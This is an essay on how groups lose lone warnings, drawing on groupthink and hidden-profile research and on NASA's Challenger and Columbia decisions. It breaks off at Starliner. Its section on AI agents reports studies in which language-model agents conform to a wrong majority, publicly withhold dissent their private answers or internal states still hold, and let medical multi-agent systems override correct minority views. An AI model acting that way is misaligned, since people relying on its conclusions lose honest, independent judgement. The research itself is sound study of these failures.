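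Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues came closest to producing groupthink experimentally in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). To make some groups cohesive, they gave them a label and had the members discuss what they had in common. To create a threat, they told some groups that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Groups that were both cohesive and under threat made poor decisions, but so did groups that were neither. In a later experiment, cohesive groups under threat did better when they had a distraction to blame for any failure. Turner and colleagues concluded that members were protecting the group's image. If so, a warning should be hardest to accept when it implies that the group has already made a mistake, as it would if the tank board had approved the weld the year before.

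The full chain has much less support than its parts. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies over 25 years. They found no published study that supported either a strict reading of the theory, on which groupthink needs every condition, or an additive one, on which each further condition makes it worse. The evidence fitted a looser reading better, on which the effect depends on the particular combination of conditions, but that reading rules out very few results. Few experiments had found that groupthink conditions led to worse decisions.

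Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes an experiment, published by Won-Woo Park in 2000, that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two had statistically significant support, while seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about one of 23 tests would be significant by chance. Aldag adds that the shortage of research has become more apparent since the 1990s.

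Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations about a crisis each team had faced in the past year. The symptoms of groupthink fell into two clusters. Pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and rationalising correlated with defective decision-making (0.44). Feelings of invulnerability, unanimity and moral rightness correlated with fewer defects and with better performance (0.47 for performance).

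The members rated their team's performance after the crisis, so success may have produced their confidence. The cluster that matters most for minority warnings was only weakly linked to poor performance (−0.19, not statistically significant). Performance in one crisis is also a poor guide to how a team treats warnings about rare dangers.

### Discussion can also amplify caution

Group polarisation is the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. It could explain why warnings are lost even in groups that are not close-knit and put no pressure on dissenters. According to Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, one cause is that members hear new arguments for the view they already prefer. People's opinions become more extreme even when they only overhear a discussion among like-minded people or read a list of other people's arguments.

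Suppose twelve arguments about the tank each double the odds in favour of their side. Eight favour starting and four favour waiting. Each reviewer arrives knowing two of the eight and one of the four, so puts the odds on starting at 2 to 1. Once the board has shared all twelve, the odds are 16 to 1. This added confidence arose without bullying, and it is justified if the arguments are sound and independent. But suppose one of the four arguments for waiting is the specialist's photographs, which ought to multiply the odds by 100 instead of 2. Correctly weighted, the evidence then favours waiting by about 3 to 1, but the board still favours starting because it heard the warning and gave it the same weight as every other argument.

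If the numbers are reversed, the same arithmetic moves the board from favouring waiting by 2 to 1 to favouring it by 16 to 1. Polarisation therefore gives a different prediction from Janis's. He expected illusions of invulnerability to make groups too bold, whereas polarisation should push a group further in the direction it already leans, whether bold or cautious. Discussion can therefore help a minority warning even when most members think the danger negligible. Officials at a safety regulator might consider a leak very unlikely and still lean towards delay because waiting would do little harm. Discussion should then make them more likely to heed a warning, but it should also produce more false alarms.

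Experiments have found that group discussion can make people either more willing to take risks or more cautious. In 1961 James Stoner asked people for the lowest odds of success at which they would advise someone to take a gamble, such as leaving a secure job for a new company. After discussion, groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted alone. Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem found the same shift in 1962 in groups that talked until they were unanimous. The members' private answers also shifted, which suggests they were sincerely persuaded. On other dilemmas groups became more cautious, for example when advising a low-paid father who was considering selling his life insurance to buy shares. Stoner's 1968 work linked the direction of the shift to values people already held.

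In 1965 Wallach and Kogan tested the effects of discussion and consensus separately. Groups that discussed the dilemmas without having to agree shifted towards risk about as much as groups that had to agree. Groups that reached agreement by exchanging ballots, with no discussion, ended up near their members' average. The shift therefore came from discussion, not from the requirement to agree. The choices were imaginary, however, and the smallest chance of failure on the questionnaire was one in ten, far above the risks in most disputes over rare catastrophes.

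Aldag and Fuller summarise Glen Whyte's rival explanation of Janis's fiascoes, which combines polarisation with the way a choice is framed. People who see a choice as being between a certain loss and a gamble often prefer the gamble, and discussion can strengthen that preference. A board that sees a $5 million weld as money lost may therefore talk itself into risking the tank's failure. If the chair presented the same weld as insurance, the discussion might start from a more cautious position.

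### Leaders, outsiders and rules

The leader's behaviour has the most consistent experimental support of any condition in Janis's model. Matie Flowers (1977) gave four-person groups a school crisis to resolve. She trained some leaders to invite opinions and others to press for their own solution and for unanimity. As in Leana's experiment, each member held some facts that the others lacked, so observers could count how many went unmentioned. Groups with directive leaders suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts.

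Aldag and Fuller object that such results are partly true by definition, because a leader who closes off discussion will get less of it. Flowers's directive leaders also both declared a preference and demanded unanimity, which a study of consensus needs to separate. Turner and Pratkanis point out that the groups with directive leaders did not make measurably worse decisions. This gap in the evidence matters less for tail risks, because an omission that may do little harm in a classroom exercise could keep the tank board from discussing a crack in the seam. Evidence from working teams is still scarce. Uitdewilligen (2022), in *Participative or directive leadership behaviors for decision making in crisis management teams*, found surprisingly little research on which style serves teams better.

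The evidence that insulation contributes to groupthink is mainly historical. Insulation was one of McCauley's best predictors, and Rusk's silence about the three outside objectors shows how it can keep objections from a group. Esser found only one laboratory study, in which insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions but also felt less invulnerable and consulted experts more often. An organisation still has good reason to hear from outsiders, since the person who has seen the danger may not belong to the group.

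The idea that a group's procedures affect groupthink has moderate support. Marceline Kroon and colleagues asked groups to play prison administrators dealing with a riot, and told some groups that they would have to account for their decisions. Those groups found it harder to agree and chose less risky options. In a second study, accountability made members share influence more evenly in groups of men but not in groups of women. Janis's suggestions included a devil's advocate and a "second-chance" meeting, where members voice their remaining doubts before a decision becomes final.

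The most direct evidence on consensus in Esser's review is an experiment by Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori, in which groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that used majority rule. The jury that acquitted the carmaker John DeLorean of drug trafficking in 1984 is a counterexample. It had to be unanimous and worked under most of Janis's conditions for groupthink, yet Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead found no symptoms of groupthink among the jurors. They attributed this mainly to the jury's methodical way of working. A unanimity rule may therefore do most of its harm in groups that have no orderly way of going through the evidence, though one experiment and one jury are too little to establish this.

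## Experiments on whether a lone warning is voiced and used

If an expert correctly puts the chance of a disaster at 1%, the disaster usually won't happen, and the people who paid for precautions on her advice may then call her an alarmist. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman, Winter and Lewis, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants in total, that tested whether people foresee this blame and withhold warnings because of it.

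### Blame for warnings that come to nothing

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risk who thought a highly dangerous new virus had a 5% chance of appearing in the next three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people if it appeared, but if it never appeared, the $10 billion would be wasted. All participants were told that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. Half were told that the public would know who gave it, and half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while worry about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. Expected blame weakened the inclination to warn but did not reverse it,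 since 4.56 is still above the midpoint of the scale.

Caviola and colleagues compared an unlikely danger with a likely one by describing a coming storm to 539 Americans. For some it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for others a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was about the same. Participants told about the unlikely storm were more afraid of blame (4.39 against 3.65) and more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously (3.67 against 3.24). The unlikely storm's possible death toll was also a hundred times larger, so some of the effect may come from the embarrassment of predicting something enormous, whatever its probability. In the same study in China, the 381 participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity with either storm.

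People whose jobs may involve such warnings gave similar answers. In a survey of 498 elected officials in American local government, respondents favoured anonymity more when warning of a 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue than of a 99% chance of losing $1 million, though the difference was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Another 500 respondents, all authors from leading machine-learning conferences, were asked about two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for. They worried more about criticism for warning of the unlikely, severe risk than of the likely, moderate one (3.56 against 2.96).

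The fear of being judged harshly for a false alarm is realistic, because judges and lawyers in another study rated a decision to warn as less justified if the danger did not occur. The same outcome bias led people to rate a physician lower after an unlucky operation.

Besides anonymity, objective evidence of the danger made people more willing to warn, and hearing someone else warn first made them much more willing. In a simulation, people with higher estimates of the danger or less fear for their reputations could set off a run of warnings from others. When a danger failed to appear, people blamed the warner less if she had said it was unlikely but worth guarding against. The welding specialist would therefore do better to tell the board "one in ten" than "this tank is going to leak". Anonymity would help her less, because the other nine reviewers would know that a warning about welds came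 from her. If nobody else has seen the photographs, she also can't count on someone else to warn first.

All of these participants responded to written scenarios, so none of them had to interrupt a chair, delay a colleague's project or go back to work the next day with the people they had alarmed. The scenarios also supplied the probability, whereas a real dissenter has to wonder whether she has misread the photographs, which gives her another reason to keep quiet. Several scenarios involved addressing the whole of society, while a reviewer speaks to nine colleagues who can question her. The studies show that people recognise a motive to stay silent, but they don't measure how many real warnings go unspoken because of it.

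Transcripts of real discussions can at least show how many people say nothing. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) analysed online chats in which 100 small groups worked on the Wason card task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. In 57 groups, everyone who posted ended with the same answer, but only 24 groups were unanimous when Shao also counted the last recorded answers of silent members. A chair who treated silence as consent would have announced agreement in 33 groups where somebody's last recorded answer was different. Some of those people may have changed their minds or left the chat without updating their answers. Participants were not risking their careers, so fear of blame probably explains little of the silence.

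### Facts that only one member knows

Speaking up is useful only if colleagues take in what they hear. Psychologists study whether they do with hidden profiles, tasks in which a group can identify the best choice only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used one about an airline choosing a long-distance pilot. Committees of three students chose among four candidates, and each student learned only six of each candidate's ten attributes.

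| | Candidates A, B and D (each) | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Facts all three members know | 4 good | 1 good, 3 bad |
| Facts only one member knows | 6 bad (2 per member) | 6 good (2 per member) |
| What each member sees | 4 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| What the committee knows in total | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

Candidate C is the best pilot, but each member starts with a reason to prefer someone else. When the researchers gave one member's share of the facts to 83 other students, only 9 chose C. When they gave all the facts to 71 students, 62 chose C. The tank board would face a similar problem if three reviewers each knew of two different faults in a tank that looked sound from the facts all three knew.

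Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985, with groups of four choosing among candidates for political office. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report that 83% of those groups chose the best candidate when everyone had all the facts, but only 18% did when some facts were private. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups in a meta-analysis and found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

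### Early bargaining and lopsided discussion

The failure comes partly from members bargaining over preferences before they have gone through the facts. They say which candidate they favour and look for one that everybody can accept. In the pilot experiment, all three members of one committee favoured the same wrong candidate. They compared preferences, found that they matched and made their choice without mentioning a single fact about any candidate. Nine reviewers who open a meeting by saying they are happy to start the tank could settle the matter just as quickly.

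Groups that do discuss the facts tend to neglect the private ones. If each of three members has an even chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact all three know will come up seven times in eight, and a fact only one knows half the time. The pilot committees mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the private ones, and they also repeated shared facts more often. Members repeated points in favour of their own preference more often than points against it.

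Listeners are also biased in how they judge facts. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite research in which people judged a fact more credible when others could confirm it, and examined a fact more critically when it contradicted what they already preferred. A lone warning is at a disadvantage on both counts because nobody else can confirm it and it goes against what the others want to do.

Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, offer forgetting as a more charitable explanation for groups' failures. In a typical hidden-profile experiment, participants study their facts, hand back the sheet and talk from memory. Lightle and colleagues gave everyone the same strong motive by paying each member of a four-person group $1 for every good attribute of the candidate the group elected and deducting 50 cents for every bad one. Groups working from memory still elected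 the best candidate in only 2 of 18 votes. When members kept their notes, groups did so in all 12 votes.

Groups are more likely to forget private facts than shared ones. Each candidate had 16 attributes, and participants correctly remembered about a third of what they had read. A private fact, which only one member had read, therefore had about a 33% chance of being remembered when the discussion began. For a fact that all four members had read, the chance that at least one would remember it was 1 − 0.67⁴, or about 80%.

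In one of these elections, the best candidate was worth $6 to each member and the candidate most members favoured beforehand was worth $2. Everyone had read the best candidate's four bad points and the favourite's four good points. The best candidate's eight good points and the favourite's four bad points were all private. A group that honestly pooled everything it remembered would, on average, have valued the best candidate at $1.05 and the favourite at $2.54.

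In a second experiment with shorter lists, participants remembered 85% of their facts. At that rate, honest pooling should have led to the right choice in 78% of votes. The groups chose correctly in 35%, about the rate expected from guessing among the three candidates. Lightle and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to facts that people remembered wrongly. When someone misremembered a shared fact, the group corrected it 88% of the time, but nobody could correct a mistake about a private fact. If groups had corrected private facts equally well, their success rate would have risen to about 67%. The groups made good use of the information they had. In 93% of votes, they chose the candidate who scored highest, or tied for highest, on the checklist they had filled in together.

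These experiments were small, with 24 and 32 students. The students formed new groups for each vote, and the votes with notes always came last. The results still suggest two precautions for the tank board. The specialist should bring the photographs rather than just describe them, and someone else should also examine the seam so that they can catch the mistake if she has misread it.

The experiments also offer some evidence on whether a consensus rule causes the failure. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues required their committees to be unanimous, as was usual in such research. Lightle and colleagues let their groups decide by secret ballot, requiring only three votes out of four, and the groups did no better. But most of those ballots were unanimous anyway, and a comparison of two separate experiments is weaker evidence than a single experiment that tests both rules.

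### Dissent helps even when the dissenter is wrong

Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to draw out private facts. Instead, their groups with conflicting information chose the best candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose information pointed to the same wrong candidate. They had tried to create disagreement by handing out conflicting facts, but a later reanalysis found that at most 15 of the 57 groups ended up with the intended mix of preferences.

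Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people which pilot they preferred before forming the committees, so nobody had to pretend to dissent. They analysed 135 committees.

| Before the discussion | Committees that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 100% |
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two favoured one wrong candidate, the third another | 28% |
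| All three favoured different wrong candidates | 25% |
| Two favoured the same wrong candidate, the third the best | 65% |
| Two favoured different wrong candidates, the third the best | 59% |

Only 2 of 28 like-minded committees succeeded, compared with 12 of 46 whose members disagreed but were all wrong. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), but video recordings of the meetings make it more believable. Committees with any disagreement talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for like-minded ones, and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. Afterwards, their members recalled nearly twice as many facts learned from one another. Even where nobody had favoured the best pilot, the extra discussion brought out more information about that candidate. Likewise, a reviewer who objects to the tank for a mistaken reason might prompt the board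 to look at the seam.

In some of these committees, one member favoured the best pilot while the other two agreed on someone else. This was the closest these committees came to having a lone warner who was right. That member had no better information than the others, yet 65% of such committees chose the best pilot. But the welding specialist faces nine colleagues rather than two. The researchers had also told every committee that its members held different facts and that one candidate was clearly the best, and safety boards are not given that kind of information.

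An earlier experiment by members of the same team (Brodbeck and colleagues, 2002) was less encouraging. Committees that split two to one found the best option only 5% of the time. Committees whose three members all disagreed found it 50% of the time, but they always included someone who had favoured it from the start. The best option stood out less clearly in that experiment, so groups had to bring out more of the facts to recognise it. One dissenter may not have prompted enough discussion to do that.

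### No false alarms and no long odds

Hidden-profile experiments measure only whether groups miss true information, not whether they accept false warnings. Their designers fix the right answer in advance and make every private fact true, so a group that accepted whatever a lone member reported would get a perfect score. A safety board that did the same would halt operations whenever a member raised a groundless fear. To learn whether groups can tell sound warnings from groundless ones, researchers would have to give some members alarming but false information.

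The facts are also unlike a warning about a catastrophe. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues chose attributes of roughly equal importance, such as good concentration or a reputation as a know-it-all. They left out extremely bad ones because the airline would already have rejected a candidate who had them. A possible ammonia leak is a single, extremely bad prospect, and how much it should count depends on its probability and the loss it would cause. The committees did not have to estimate either. A leak might be harder to overlook than a pilot's reputation as a know-it-all, but it might also be easier to dismiss as far-fetched.

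Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, describe a task closer to a disaster, in which four people must choose whether to evacuate to a hill, a town beyond a tunnel or a city across a bridge. All four know that the town and the city have shelter or supplies ready, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave the hill, which has a driveway as well as trails.

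On three tasks of this kind, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. Even in these tasks, the danger is practically certain once someone puts the facts together. A tail risk would still be unlikely after the board had heard everything, and the members would have to decide whether it was worth acting on.

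### AI agents in the seats

Researchers have recently replaced human participants with AI agents, language models that exchange messages and then each give an answer. They can rerun the same meeting with one thing changed, or ask an agent privately what it would say, which is difficult with people. Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 hidden profiles. Groups with divided information answered correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Discussion helped less in larger groups, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

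The agents were bad at sharing facts but good at reasoning about them. When every agent had to disclose all it knew in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93%. Under a short procedure, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 80% and brought two Gemini models from below 20% to above 70%. Telling one agent to play the dissenter helped some models and harmed others.

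Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, used a controller to decide which agent should speak next. After each message, every agent reports its estimate of how likely each option is. If the group becomes more than 70% confident early on, although the latest message added little evidence, the controller flags premature consensus. It can then ask the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's average to challenge the leading option. It directs requests for new facts to the agent that has spoken least. Across 12 models, this improved accuracy over fixed and unstructured discussion. A human chair who had collected written estimates could also call first on the person who disagreed most, but could not try out several possible next messages and compare their effects before choosing one, as the controller can.

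*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents tell the group with what they answer in private, using nine models tested in August and September 2026. An agent withholds dissent if its private answer differs from the majority's but it gives the group the majority's answer.

Their mathematical model gives a condition for a small minority with the right answer to grow. Let *c* be the probability that a dissenting agent withholds its view, *a* the probability that an agent that withholds its view also adopts the majority's answer in private, and *γ* the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. The minority grows if (1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*, or equivalently if *c* < *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *a* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.6, *c* must be below about 55%. At these values, the minority grows by about a quarter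 in each round if agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, and shrinks by about a sixth if they withhold it 70% of the time.

Groups generally gained less from discussion the further they were above their limit, although this was unclear on one of the four sets of tasks. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. When the researchers forced every dissenting agent to state the majority's answer, nearly all the benefit of discussion disappeared, which is good evidence that withholding causes the loss. Forbidding agents to withhold helped only one of the four models in that test, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

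Agents withheld dissent least often when a private clue ruled out an option on its own, and most often when the clue was weak compared with the shared evidence. This fits the cascade model, in which the specialist speaks up and colleagues with milder doubts stay quiet. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, withheld dissent less often, but they privately adopted the majority's answer more often and tended to share only facts that supported their own answer. The same models gained more from discussion when reasoning was switched off.

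A private answer may still reflect the pressure of the discussion, so *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined the internal activity of four models. One test statement concerned the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. To answer Madrid, an agent has to work out the unstated premise that the country is Spain. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Between 8% and 90% of agents gave in, depending on the model. In three of the models, the internal activity of agents that gave in still represented the original country (or its equivalent in other questions) well above the level for an unrelated one. The fourth model did so clearly only when the researchers hid its earlier answer. Ni and Zou call such agents silent dissenters, but caution that representing a premise is not the same as believing it.

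Hiding the earlier answer also changed how often agents gave in. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when its first answer stayed in view and on 89% when that answer was hidden. If people behave similarly, a reviewer who writes down her estimate before the meeting and keeps it in front of her will be harder to talk out of it.

People may behave differently from AI agents. Shao replayed the 100 chat groups with AI agents, giving each agent the answer that one participant had held before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, people reached full agreement 51% of the time. The agents replaying those groups did so 85% of the time, or 96% with reasoning switched on. On a reworded version of the puzzle, 74% of the agent groups with reasoning on agreed on a wrong answer. Experiments with agents can suggest how a group might lose a warning, but they probably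 exaggerate how often groups of people lose one.

The agents' readiness to agree is a problem in itself when people rely on their conclusions. Some medical systems have several agents play specialists, discuss a case and produce one answer. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) audited six designs on 14,400 test cases. In 5.1% of cases, a minority of the agents had the right answer but the system gave the majority's wrong one. In one such case, an agent noticed enlarged ventricles on a scan, but the final answer followed two agents that considered them normal.

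The 5.1% figure understates the risk to a lone correct view, because the total also includes cases where no such view arose. The rate was below 4% when a system first combined its agents' opinions, and between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. This increase does not prove that more discussion does harm, because later rounds probably contain harder cases, since a system has less reason to continue once its agents agree. An automated auditor made all these judgements. In a check against medical experts on 400 examples of various failures, it missed 6 failures and reported 48 that the experts did not accept, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

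An agent's title could matter more than its evidence. In 29% of cases, a system treated an agent's role as reason enough to accept its view. One system sided with the agent labelled "Radiology" against two other specialists without checking the scan again. Such a system would probably accept a welding specialist's warning whether or not she had read the photographs correctly. Zhu and colleagues counted the correct minority views that systems lost but not the mistaken ones that systems accepted, so their audit reports a miss rate but no false-alarm rate.

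## What accident inquiries found about overruled engineers

In the experiments, nobody's career or life depended on whether a warning got through. Both can be at stake when an engineer objects to flying a spacecraft, and after a flight goes wrong, investigators ask who objected and who listened. Four decisions at NASA, the US space agency, left unusually full records. Everyone aboard two of the flights died, seven people on each, and the crews of the other two came home.

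### Challenger and the night before launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony from both organisations to reconstruct the day before the launch almost hour by hour.

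At 2 p.m. on 27 January, NASA's mission managers discussed how a very cold night would affect the launch site's drains and water systems. They decided to continue the countdown and asked everyone to call if a problem arose. About half an hour later, Roger Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers met in Utah and agreed that the cold threatened the O-rings. One forecast was as low as 18°F (−8°C), far below anything in their data.

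Thiokol raised the matter with Marshall by telephone at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy manager for the shuttle, heard a recommendation to delay and thought managers higher up should know. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter higher.

The main teleconference began three hours later. When a booster ignites, the rising pressure forces the joint slightly open, and the O-ring has to spring back within a fraction of a second to fill the gap. Thiokol's bench tests suggested that cold rubber did this too slowly. On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), more soot had blown past the seals than on any other flight. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F, and the forecast for launch time the next morning was 26°F (−3°C).

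Marshall's managers objected that gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Commission that the data were not totally conclusive but showed things "going in the wrong direction". Thiokol's charts listed only the flights with damaged seals, which made the warm flight look like a good counterexample. In the full record, all three earlier launches below 61°F (16°C) had damaged seals, compared with four of the 21 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage. This is still thin evidence, because it depends on three flights and a cut-off chosen afterwards, but nobody presented it on the call.

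George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, disliked Thiokol's reasoning but said he would not launch against its advice. Reinartz, who had worked with Hardy for 25 years, told the Commission that he took Hardy's statement literally. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto. Its managers asked to leave the call for five minutes to reconsider, and they were gone for about 35.

During this private caucus, Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again and stopped when they saw it had no effect. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. He told Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had opposed the launch until then. According to the Online Ethics Center, he reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own company's management. Mason, Lund and two other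 managers agreed to recommend the launch, and none of the engineers had a vote. When Thiokol came back on the line, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly blames the launch on this caucus and calls it an unethical way to decide.

The burden of proof determines what a group does when the evidence is inconclusive. In NASA's normal reviews, contractors had to certify in writing that their hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified that on this night he felt he had to prove that the boosters would fail, and the data could not show that. Suppose everyone on the call had agreed that the cold seals had a one-in-ten chance of failing. That risk would have stopped the launch if Thiokol had to show that launching was safe, but not if Thiokol had to show that the boosters would fail. Requiring proof of failure therefore defeats nearly every warning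 about an unlikely disaster, since the person giving the warning usually agrees that the disaster probably won't happen.

The senior NASA managers who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. They also did not clearly understand a warning from another contractor, Rockwell, about ice on the launch pad. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of paperwork from the flight's readiness reviews. It thought it "highly unlikely" that these managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

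The need for agreement was only part of why the engineers lost. It protected their warning as long as Thiokol officially backed it, because Hardy would not overrule the company. But it also gave anyone who wanted to launch a reason to press Thiokol to change its position. The company's hierarchy then allowed four managers to do so without the engineers' consent.

### Pressure on the night and habit over the years

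The teleconference shows several of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, and Esser and other psychologists coded it that way. Lund gave in to direct pressure, Reinartz kept bad news from his superiors as a mindguard would, and people took silence on the line for unanimity. But the participants hardly resembled the close-knit groups Janis had in mind. More than thirty people from a contractor and its customer took part at three sites, and the engineers argued openly.

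The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her idea as people gradually redefining an anomaly as normal.

Thiokol's designers had expected the O-rings to suffer no damage. When one came back eroded in 1981, engineers measured the damage, calculated that a seal could survive much more, and approved further flights. From then on, they treated damage within that limit as expected. When damage exceeded it, they did a new analysis and often raised the limit. In 1985, after gas had got past a main seal and eroded the backup, Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived it for six flights in a row.

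On Vaughan's account, engineers and managers followed the official procedure for accepting a known risk, and each approval became a precedent for the next. Nobody had to break a rule or silence a colleague for this to happen. The same respect for procedure put Boisjoly at a disadvantage the night before the launch. His colleagues expected figures to justify a safety limit, and he had only soot, a few bench tests and a strong suspicion.

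Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan's view of the earlier years. He told the Commission that tests of how the seals behaved just after ignition had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in conditions he had data for. A secret ballot of Thiokol's engineers before one of the 1985 flights might therefore have shown that they were worried but still approved the launch, whereas one held during the caucus would have shown strong opposition. Normalisation explains why the shuttle was still flying with seals that were known to fail, but Challenger flew that morning because of pressure.

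The 24 successful flights before Challenger's last launch were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The shuttle eventually made 135 flights, two of which ended in disaster. If every flight carried that risk, a run of 24 safe flights would happen about 70% of the time. The damaged seals that came back from some of those flights were a better guide to the danger than the safe landings.

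### Columbia and the photographs nobody took

Vaughan's other main example was foam insulation, which had come off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the craft on many flights without causing a disaster. In October 2002, a large piece came off near the front of the tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers for the first time classed this kind of loss as an "action" to follow up instead of an anomaly, which was a more serious category. At the review for the next flight, they accepted with little question that it was safe to fly.

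When Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam struck its left wing. Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight* recounts that engineers at Marshall noticed the strike on video the next morning. The images showed the impact but not how badly it had damaged the wing, so several engineers wanted military satellites to photograph it, but nobody took the photographs. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February.

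Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, reported that three requests for images never reached the leader of the mission management team. NASA officially withdrew one informal request, and an official at its headquarters turned down an offer of help from an Air Force agency. In a fuller account later that month, the Board reported that the team's leader, Linda Ham, did hear that somebody wanted images. She asked other managers, but not the engineers assessing the damage, whether anyone had a formal requirement for them. She found nobody who did and ended the request. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote a strongly worded e-mail protesting the decision but never sent it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

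The engineers had to show that the photographs were necessary, which was hard to do without first seeing the damage. The Board pointed out that they had to prove the situation was unsafe, whereas NASA usually required proof that it was safe. This reversal made even less sense than it had on the eve of Challenger's launch, because the engineers were asking only for information. If they had put the chance of fatal damage at 1%, and the chance that NASA could rescue a crew it knew to be in danger at 20%, the photographs would have had a 1-in-500 chance of saving seven lives. Taking them would have required some staff time and perhaps a few hours of turning the shuttle to face a camera. Nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome, Furniss reports, but this uncertainty was a poor reason not to take them.

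NASA was also under pressure to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the Board there was no undue pressure, but many of the workforce said there was, and the Board believed the workforce. The deadline helps explain why managers were quick to accept the earlier foam loss, but it is harder to show that it affected the decision about photographs.

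Consensus-seeking had little to do with why the requests failed. They went up separate chains of command and lapsed in phone calls and e-mails, and the engineers and managers never met to try to agree on them. Because only formal requirements counted under the procedure, Ham could end the request without learning why the engineers had made it. Elsewhere in its report, the Board described managers and engineers as overconfident and too ready to defer to layers of regulation.

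### Starliner and a dissent that prevailed

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station for a planned stay of one to two weeks. Five of its thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time it could not move towards the station. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent much of the summer deciding whether the astronauts should come home in the same capsule.

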